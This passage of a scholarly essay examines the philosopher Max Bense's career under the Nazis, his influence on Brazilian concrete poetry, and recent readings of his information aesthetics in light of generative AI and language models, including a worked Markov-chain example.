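In the commemorative volume of 2000 the rector, Günter Pritschow, gave a friendly account of Bense's life under the Nazis. He said Bense could not qualify as a university lecturer straight after his doctorate because he was unwilling to spend the required six months at an *Ordensburg*, a Nazi training college. Bense planned to leave for America in 1939, but the war prevented him. Pritschow added that Stuttgart had wanted a professor who was Protestant, Swabian and not a former Nazi. Bense met two of the conditions, and a physicist settled the third by pointing out that Strasbourg, Bense's birthplace, had once belonged to the duchy of Swabia. Pritschow took the *Ordensburg* story from a draft by Walther-Bense, so it depends on the person closest to Bense.

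Bense had published more than 200 articles, reviews, portraits and radio pieces by the end of 1938, according to an estimate by Walther that Bonitz quotes. That year he also published *Abendländische Leidenschaft* (Western passion) and *Vom Wesen deutscher Denker* (on the nature of German thinkers), a history of philosophy that, as Zittel notes, passes over Hegel. A third book attacked Ludwig Klages, a philosopher who regarded the intellect as the enemy of life. The Catholic theologian Balthasar (1938) reviewed it in *Bense, Max, Anti-Klages oder von der Würde des Menschen*. None of the three is in the philosophy volume of Walther's edition of Bense's *Ausgewählte Schriften* (1997). That volume includes his books of 1934 and 1935 but nothing from between then and 1946.

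Skowronski (2019), in *Max Benses Abendländische Leidenschaft (1938)*, uses one of the missing books to study the relationship between philosophy and politics under National Socialism. She treats Bense as a case in the intellectual life of the period, a broader question than whether he was a Nazi. Staying away from a party college would suggest some distance from the regime, but it is little evidence of what he published, and publishing in 1938 does not make him a supporter.

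Nake explains information aesthetics as a reaction to the Nazis' use of emotion. That may be why Bense found an audience after 1945, but it explains less about Bense himself, who was already thinking about a mathematics of style in 1940.

The institutions that keep his papers have not protected him from such research. Zittel and Skowronski both belong to the Stuttgart research centre, which works with Marbach and ZKM and has the support of Bense's heirs. The kindest judgments come from birthday speeches and exhibition publicity. ZKM's short biography leaves out the books of 1938, going from the doctorate of 1937 to a job at the chemical combine I.G. Farben, "war duties" and Jena. The press announcement even names his employer as Bayer, which was then part of I.G. Farben. Personal closeness to Bense does not predict the verdict either. Nake came from his circle and judged the numerical aesthetics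 more harshly than Zittel does.

### What Brazilian artists changed

The strongest evidence of Bense's international influence comes from Brazil. In 1959 he came into contact with Haroldo de Campos and other Brazilian concrete poets, who used words as visual and acoustic material. He exhibited their work in Stuttgart that year, probably the first exhibition of concrete poetry in Germany, according to Leopold. Bense and Walther travelled to Brazil four times between 1961 and 1964, and in 1965 he published *Brasilianische Intelligenz* (Brazilian intelligence) about what he had seen.

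Bense admired Brasília, Brazil's new capital, as the work of people who looked ahead rather than back into history. According to Leopold, he saw it as a cybernetic design, a city that organizes itself. The example helps his critics, because architects had designed Brasília and a government had built it, which made it an extreme case of planning from above.

De Campos promoted information aesthetics in Brazil throughout the 1960s, but Wolfson (2022), in *After the “new aesthetic”*, finds that Brazilian poets and artists did not simply adopt it. He argues that Bense's generative aesthetics led to a total "entropy" of meaning. The Brazilians used cybernetics and information theory to make participatory works about figures, bodies and politics. In 1964 the artist Waldemar Cordeiro presented a "new figuration" as a corrective to the utopian side of concrete art. He kept working with technology,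 and in 1968 he and Giorgio Moscati made *Beabá*, a computer program that sorts and combines letters.

Wolfson's word "entropy" is a little unfair, since Bense wanted improbable order, not an even mixture. But he did want artificial poetry to use words without making them carry meaning. He also exhibited Lygia Clark's "variable objects", and wrote that they were mathematical so far as they were constructed and kinetic so far as they allowed improvisation. His aesthetic measure, however, did not account for the person improvising. The Brazilian works suggest that information theory did not force artists to exclude meaning or the audience, and that Bense chose to exclude them from his theory.

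### A professor who provoked

Masetto Bonitz wrote *Diskursive Unruhe* (discursive unrest) as a doctoral thesis in German literature at the Humboldt University in Berlin. He belongs to the Stuttgart research centre, and in 2016 he was the first to catalogue all of Bense's letters in Marbach. His book covers 1945 to 1956. He argues that Bense provoked extreme approval and extreme rejection, knew how to use both, and made this division the programme of his philosophy. Bonitz therefore reads the texts together with the circumstances in which Bense wrote them. The letters show Bense joining projects with enthusiasm and leaving them after harsh criticism.

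They also show how others kept him at a distance. In 1954 Hans Werner Richter, who ran Gruppe 47, the best-known circle of post-war German writers, apologised to Bense for never having invited him, but still did not invite him. Richter blamed Stuttgart, which he said had the odd property of being overlooked.

Bonitz draws on the scholar Bettina Thiers to discuss technocracy. In 1986 Dieter Rudolf Knoell had accused Bense of making technology absolute and ignoring ideology. Thiers replies that conservatives such as Arnold Gehlen and left-wing thinkers such as Herbert Marcuse were both attacking technology at the time, while Bense, who stood between them, wanted to understand it. This describes Bense's intentions fairly, but it does not settle who should do the planning in a technical society.

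Bonitz has a more original answer to the charge that Bense reduced mind to machinery. He starts from Bense's 1961 poem "jetzt" (now). Bense printed a passage in which Hegel observes that a "now" has already ceased to be when someone points to it, and below it his own version, which repeats *jetzt* more than forty times. He gave the entropy of Hegel's passage as −0.571 and that of his own as −0.049. If he was counting syllables, as Fucks did, his own figure is much closer to zero because the only word in his version with more than one syllable is *dieses* (this), which occurs three times.

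Bonitz writes that a Zuse computer produced "jetzt" in 1959 under Bense's direction. If Robillard is right that Bense never used a computer, someone else must have operated it. Bonitz also cites a copy of the Hegel passage with Bense's underlinings, which suggests that Bense made the selection by hand. He concludes that for Bense some human existence always remains in what a computer generates. This is easy to see in "jetzt", since Hegel supplied the words and Bense decided what to do with them. The poem is good evidence against the idea that Bense wanted to remove people from writing. It also fits poorly with his definition of artificial poetry, which allows no consciousness behind the text.

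## Bense reread after generative AI, 2019 to 2026

### An ancestor of generative art

According to Coppola (2025), in *Das Künstliche dichten*, AI's arrival in the arts has led to a rediscovery of Bense's work, and his information aesthetics now has a reputation as a precursor. Catani (2025), in *„Art is the only ethical use of AI“*, traces generative art back to the conceptual art of the 1960s and above all to Bense, Nees and Nake. She places Bense's 1965 definition of generative aesthetics beside a 2009 definition by the American artist Philip Galanter, who calls art generative when the artist hands control to a system that works with some autonomy.

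The two definitions differ over control. Bense wanted to produce aesthetic states deliberately and methodically, while Galanter's definition starts with the artist giving up some control. Catani and Bense are closer on where the art lies. Catani is more interested in the whole process of generation than in any finished text, and Bense said in 1965 that the program was the essential part of artificial art.

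Robillard asks whether Bense was a visionary and gives a qualified answer. In Bense's favour, he cites *Programmierung des Schönen* (programming the beautiful, 1960), in which Bense thought about the smallest unit of an image and so sketched the principle of the pixel. But the statistical view of the world came from Wiener, and "programming" in the title did not yet mean writing instructions for a computer.

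Bense borrowed from the logician Rudolf Carnap a way to measure the content of a phrase such as "red and sweet and reachable". Each of the three terms can be replaced by its opposite, so there are eight combinations. Bense saw the same kind of thinking in the concrete poet Eugen Gomringer, who placed a few words on a page as a "constellation" for the reader to connect. Robillard objects that Gomringer's reader can read the words in any order, whereas a program needs a stored list of terms and an exact instruction for every step.

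Robillard credits Nake with later working out that a programmed image is peculiar in existing both as an algorithm that a computer executes and as a visible surface that people experience. Nake says that the computer also interprets the program, but can do so in only one way. Robillard extends the idea to science with a program from a French marine energy institute. It takes wave statistics recorded by a buoy, adds random values and draws a different sea each time. Nobody has seen these seas, so a viewer has to know the algorithm to understand what the picture is evidence of.

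Robillard also thinks that the limits of a purely rational, technical civilization are now obvious, not least from the climate crisis. In the end, he is less interested in whether Bense foresaw the present than in how Bense changed ways of making and thinking about images.

Scholars disagree about whether AI art is new. In *AI Aesthetics*, written in spring 2025, Thon and Wilde stress its continuities with older media. When photography appeared, people were already discussing a machine that makes pictures partly by itself, and when photography went digital, they worried about the lost link to physical reality. Thon and Wilde see nothing categorically new in the power of AI images to mislead, although they find it striking how easily the images can do so.

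In a conversation published by Bruhn and Weinstock (2025) in *Generativität*, the American artist Tyler Hobbs explains what he sees as a new practice in art made with hand-written code. Artists who wrote programs used to pick a few good results to exhibit. For *Fidenza* (2021), Hobbs released 999 images from one algorithm without choosing among them. Bense had gone further than selecting when he edited Nees's drawings for *rot*. Robillard found a proof on which Bense had crossed out the bottom row of figures and Nees's signature, perhaps only to fit the square page.

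Hobbs says that the complexity of the whole range of possible images is what matters in such work. A program that colours every pixel black or white at random can produce an enormous number of images that look much the same. Gunzenhäuser's measure scores each image separately, so it cannot show whether a program's thousandth image adds anything to the first.

### Natural, artificial and post-artificial texts

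The literary scholar Hannes Bajohr has made the most use of Bense's distinction between natural and artificial poetry. *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts* (Bajohr, 2024) begins with a trick by Theo Lutz. In December 1960 Lutz published his second computer poem, which used a Christmas vocabulary, in the youth magazine *Ja und Nein*. He signed it "electronus" and did not explain it until the next issue. His earlier Kafka sentences had appeared with an explanation. Bajohr, citing Kurt Beals and Scott Rettberg, ranks them as the second experiment with digital literature in any language.

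One letter writer complained about "such modern poets". Another did not understand the poem but liked it and felt that there was something behind it. Only one recognised that a computer had written it. Bajohr concludes that, by default, readers expect an unknown text to have been written by a human being who wanted to say something. Bense had defined artificial poetry by its origin, but the letters show that readers can hardly tell that origin from the text.

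Bajohr thinks large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are making the distinction obsolete. He uses the word "post-artificial" for two developments. One is that human and machine writing are blending, because people write with tools that complete and rephrase their sentences, while the models learn from what people have written. The other is that readers first assume a human author and then begin to doubt it. Bajohr does not believe anyone can live with this doubt permanently, so he expects readers to stop asking who or what wrote a text. They would stop asking first about advertising and routine information, and last about literature, which they still connect most closely with an author.

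Parts of this forecast have held up. Bajohr wrote that machine learning could not yet write entire novels but would manage formulaic ones very soon, and by the following year Thon and Wilde reported countless AI-generated novels on sale at Amazon. The indifference he predicted is less evident. Thon and Wilde describe suspicion towards every new image or video, which corresponds to Bajohr's stage of doubt.

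Bense had expected machines to produce a pure poetry that did without meaning. Bajohr thinks such poetry would now have to come from people who no longer try to make sense, because language models are most convincing when they write what people expect. His example is Kristen Mueller, whose pages contain only the impression of lines and blocks of text, without any letters.

Strangeness is weak evidence of a human author, though. In 1959 Lutz's program produced strange sentences using only random numbers and a word list. Readers can also mistake human writing for a machine's. Around 2011 many people enjoyed the nonsense of the Twitter account @horse_ebooks, which they took for a broken advertising bot, and were disappointed to learn that a group of artists had been writing it. Bajohr tells this story himself and accepts that nothing can fully remove the doubt about whether a text's author is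 human.

Coppola disputes Bajohr's reading of Bense. Bajohr describes artificial poetry as requiring no assumption of a consciousness at all. Coppola points to the next lines of Bense's essay, where Bense says that the distinction between natural and artificial poetry is mainly one between ideal types, and that probably only approximations to them exist. A natural poem in strict metre, for instance, already has artificial features. Bajohr also speaks of ideal types, so the two differ little on the definition.

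They differ more over what Bense's artificial writing was. Coppola examines Bense's 1961 collection *Bestandteile des Vorüber* (roughly, components of what passes). In its afterword, Bense says that some passages came from a machine but that most of the texts consciously imitate what machines can do. One text, a poem, follows the pattern of the Carnap example, taking three phrases, "red", "there" and "has ceased to be", through all eight combinations of affirmation and negation.

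Another text records a train journey from Stuttgart to Hamburg on 18 October 1959, with the ticket number and the traveller's passing thoughts. It then includes lines from Lutz's printout, among them "not every look is near". The wording is unchanged, but lines that expressed no one's thoughts in the printout are now part of the traveller's. Coppola calls this hybrid authorship and argues that Bense wanted to merge human and machine writing, not to replace one with the other. Her argument is convincing for the poems, but she also insists that Bense's poetry was a separate field and not an application of his theory, so the poems cannot establish what the theory meant.

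In *Wie rationale Maschinen romantisch wurden*, Schönthaler explains that Bense never learned to program and that specialists produced his machine-made passages at the computer for him. Schönthaler is more interested in why Bense wanted a computer at all. For Bense's circle, it stood for an anti-romantic way of writing, in which rules replaced an inspired author expressing an inner world.

Schönthaler uses the novelist Daniel Kehlmann to show how much has changed in sixty years. In February 2020, Kehlmann travelled to Silicon Valley to write a story by exchanging sentences with a language program. He came home with a speech about the experiment and a few sample sentences, but no story. Kehlmann does not believe in rules for writing, so he is a clear example of Bense's natural poet. Schönthaler argues that such a writer would hardly have gone near a computer around 1960.

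Computers still run on logic and mathematics, but Schönthaler observes that people often cannot trace a computer's behaviour back to those principles, and in many cases no longer want to. They hope the machine will be surprising, original or moving. He calls this "algorithmic postrationality", and suspects that a romantic image of computers helps them enter areas of life where people would have resisted a cold calculating machine. Bense also wanted surprise, which is why he valued random numbers. Traceability has changed more, since anyone with Lutz's word list and the random numbers could work out how a sentence had been produced.

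### Mersch's case against calculated art

The philosopher Dieter Mersch places Bense in a much more critical history. In *Kreativität und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), he argued that mathematics has inner limits and that AI research works with a simplistic idea of art. *Kann KI Kunst?* (Mersch 2025) begins the prehistory of machine aesthetics with a chapter on Bense's theory of measure. The book's general thesis is that the look of an AI image depends only on the underlying mathematics, which is not itself aesthetic.

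One of Mersch's examples is *The Next Rembrandt* (2016), a portrait of a man who never existed. Its makers analysed 346 paintings attributed to Rembrandt, separated the layers of colour pixel by pixel, and measured the distances within the faces. The result is a 3D print on plastic. Mersch objects that such a process handles only what a picture depicts, cut off from its material and context. He adds that the portrait is a probability value, since another run would have yielded another image, and that it therefore lacks the necessity people expect of a work of art.

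The objection about material and context also applies to Bense's measure, which kept only the frequencies of the signs. The objection about necessity is weaker, because a painter could also have painted a different picture, and whether the finished one is compelling depends on what is on the canvas. Mersch also discusses *Théâtre D'Opéra Spatial*, which won Jason Allen a prize in Colorado in 2022. By his own account, Allen needed at least 624 text prompts and adjustments and then edited the image by hand, so he did not simply accept the first result, whether or not his taste was good.

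Mersch also calls AI images a "statistical mean", which is misleading. The mean of a fair die is 3.5, which no throw can show. An image generator likewise draws one case from a distribution, and an average of all the cases would be a blur. His complaint about clichés, such as lonely figures in front of vast landscapes, is better founded. The musician Holly Herndon, who builds models herself and took part in the conversation with Hobbs, agrees that large models often capture a "midness or average". She responds by making her own training data, so she does not regard the cliché as an unavoidable result of calculating with probabilities.

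Mersch denies that AI images are a new avant-garde, because they bring back realism, central perspective and storytelling, which modern art had discarded. Nees's drawings consisted of abstract lines, so if Mersch is right about how current images look, Bense is a forerunner of their method but not their style.

Trogemann, Heck and Kuhn (2020) replied in *Kommentar* to an earlier essay by Mersch, *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence*. They agreed with many of his points but objected to his understanding of algorithms and art. The essay also deliberately leaves out questions of power, which is a real omission when the subject is images, because whoever selects the training data also influences what the images look like.

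### Learned probabilities

A simple text generator is the easiest place to see how much of Bense's method survives in current systems. Catani describes a 2020 artwork by the designer Behnaz Farahi in which two women wear masks with eighteen artificial eyes each. The eyelashes blink a text in Morse code. A Markov chain, which chooses each sign according to the signs just before it, generates this text from an essay by the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak.

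Bense's own example of an order with some innovation, "snow is thunderstorm is rain is summer", can serve as a miniature corpus for a Markov chain. "Is" always follows "snow", "thunderstorm" and "rain". After "is" come "thunderstorm", "rain" and "summer", once each, so each has a probability of 1/3. A chain that starts with "snow" and stops at "summer" produces the new line "snow is rain is summer" with a probability of 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. If the chain uses the last two words, it can only reproduce Bense's line, because "snow is" leads only to "thunderstorm", "thunderstorm is" only to "rain" and "rain is" only to "summer".

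Catani compares this procedure with language models, which also work with probabilities but consider a far larger context. They can do so without merely copying because their neural networks, trained on vast amounts of text, calculate probabilities even for sequences that never occurred in that text. Copying is still a danger, and Mat Dryhurst, Herndon's artistic partner, says that a model badly trained on twentieth-century art may only be able to produce things that look like Picasso.

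Lutz's program and current models therefore share selection by probability and the idea that each result is one instance of a class. Nake's main objection to information aesthetics was that Shannon's formula describes a source of messages and not a single work. This objection does not apply to a language model, which is such a source because it assigns a probability to every possible next sign. One could calculate its entropy properly, though the number would still not measure the quality of a poem.

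Generative aesthetics was also supposed to extract a structure from existing works and impose it on new material. *The Next Rembrandt* follows this procedure fairly closely. But Bense wanted an abstract description of the structure as an intermediate step, and a large model offers nothing as readable as Nees's accounts of his programs. Catani writes that the training data of today's models are so vast and opaque that their biases often become visible only in the output. Some artists refuse to work this way. The American poet and programmer Allison Parrish writes small models of her own instead of using pretrained ones and discloses their source texts, and in this respect she is closer to Lutz than to the makers of chatbots. For one bot she used two old books, on astrology and on the ocean.

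Language models learn from human texts, which also complicates Bense's claim that no one's world exists before an artificial text. Bajohr retells a story from the journalist John Seabrook, who was writing to his son and wanted to begin "I am pleased that". When he reached the *p*, Google's writing assistant suggested "proud of you", and Seabrook felt ashamed that the machine had been more thoughtful than he was. Bajohr points out that the suggestion came up because other users had expressed such feelings often enough. By Bense's definition, it has only a material origin. But that material records what people have written to those they care about, so it contains much more than a list of sixteen nouns does.

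The greatest difference is in how people's judgments enter the system. Bense wanted a score that did not depend on anyone's taste. Dryhurst says that beauty in the image generator Stable Diffusion is whatever people most often tagged as beautiful in its training data. This standard depends on people's choices, although it looks objective. Catani, following the novelist Berit Glanz, also points to the badly paid workers who sort, tag and rate such data. When developers also tune a model on which of two outputs people prefer, those people's taste directly shapes the model's probabilities.

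Lutz offers a closer precedent for such tuning than Bense does. In 1959 Lutz sketched a program that would learn from its own "meaningful" sentences. With sixteen nouns and sixteen adjectives, the program had no way to identify them, so a reader would have had to do it.
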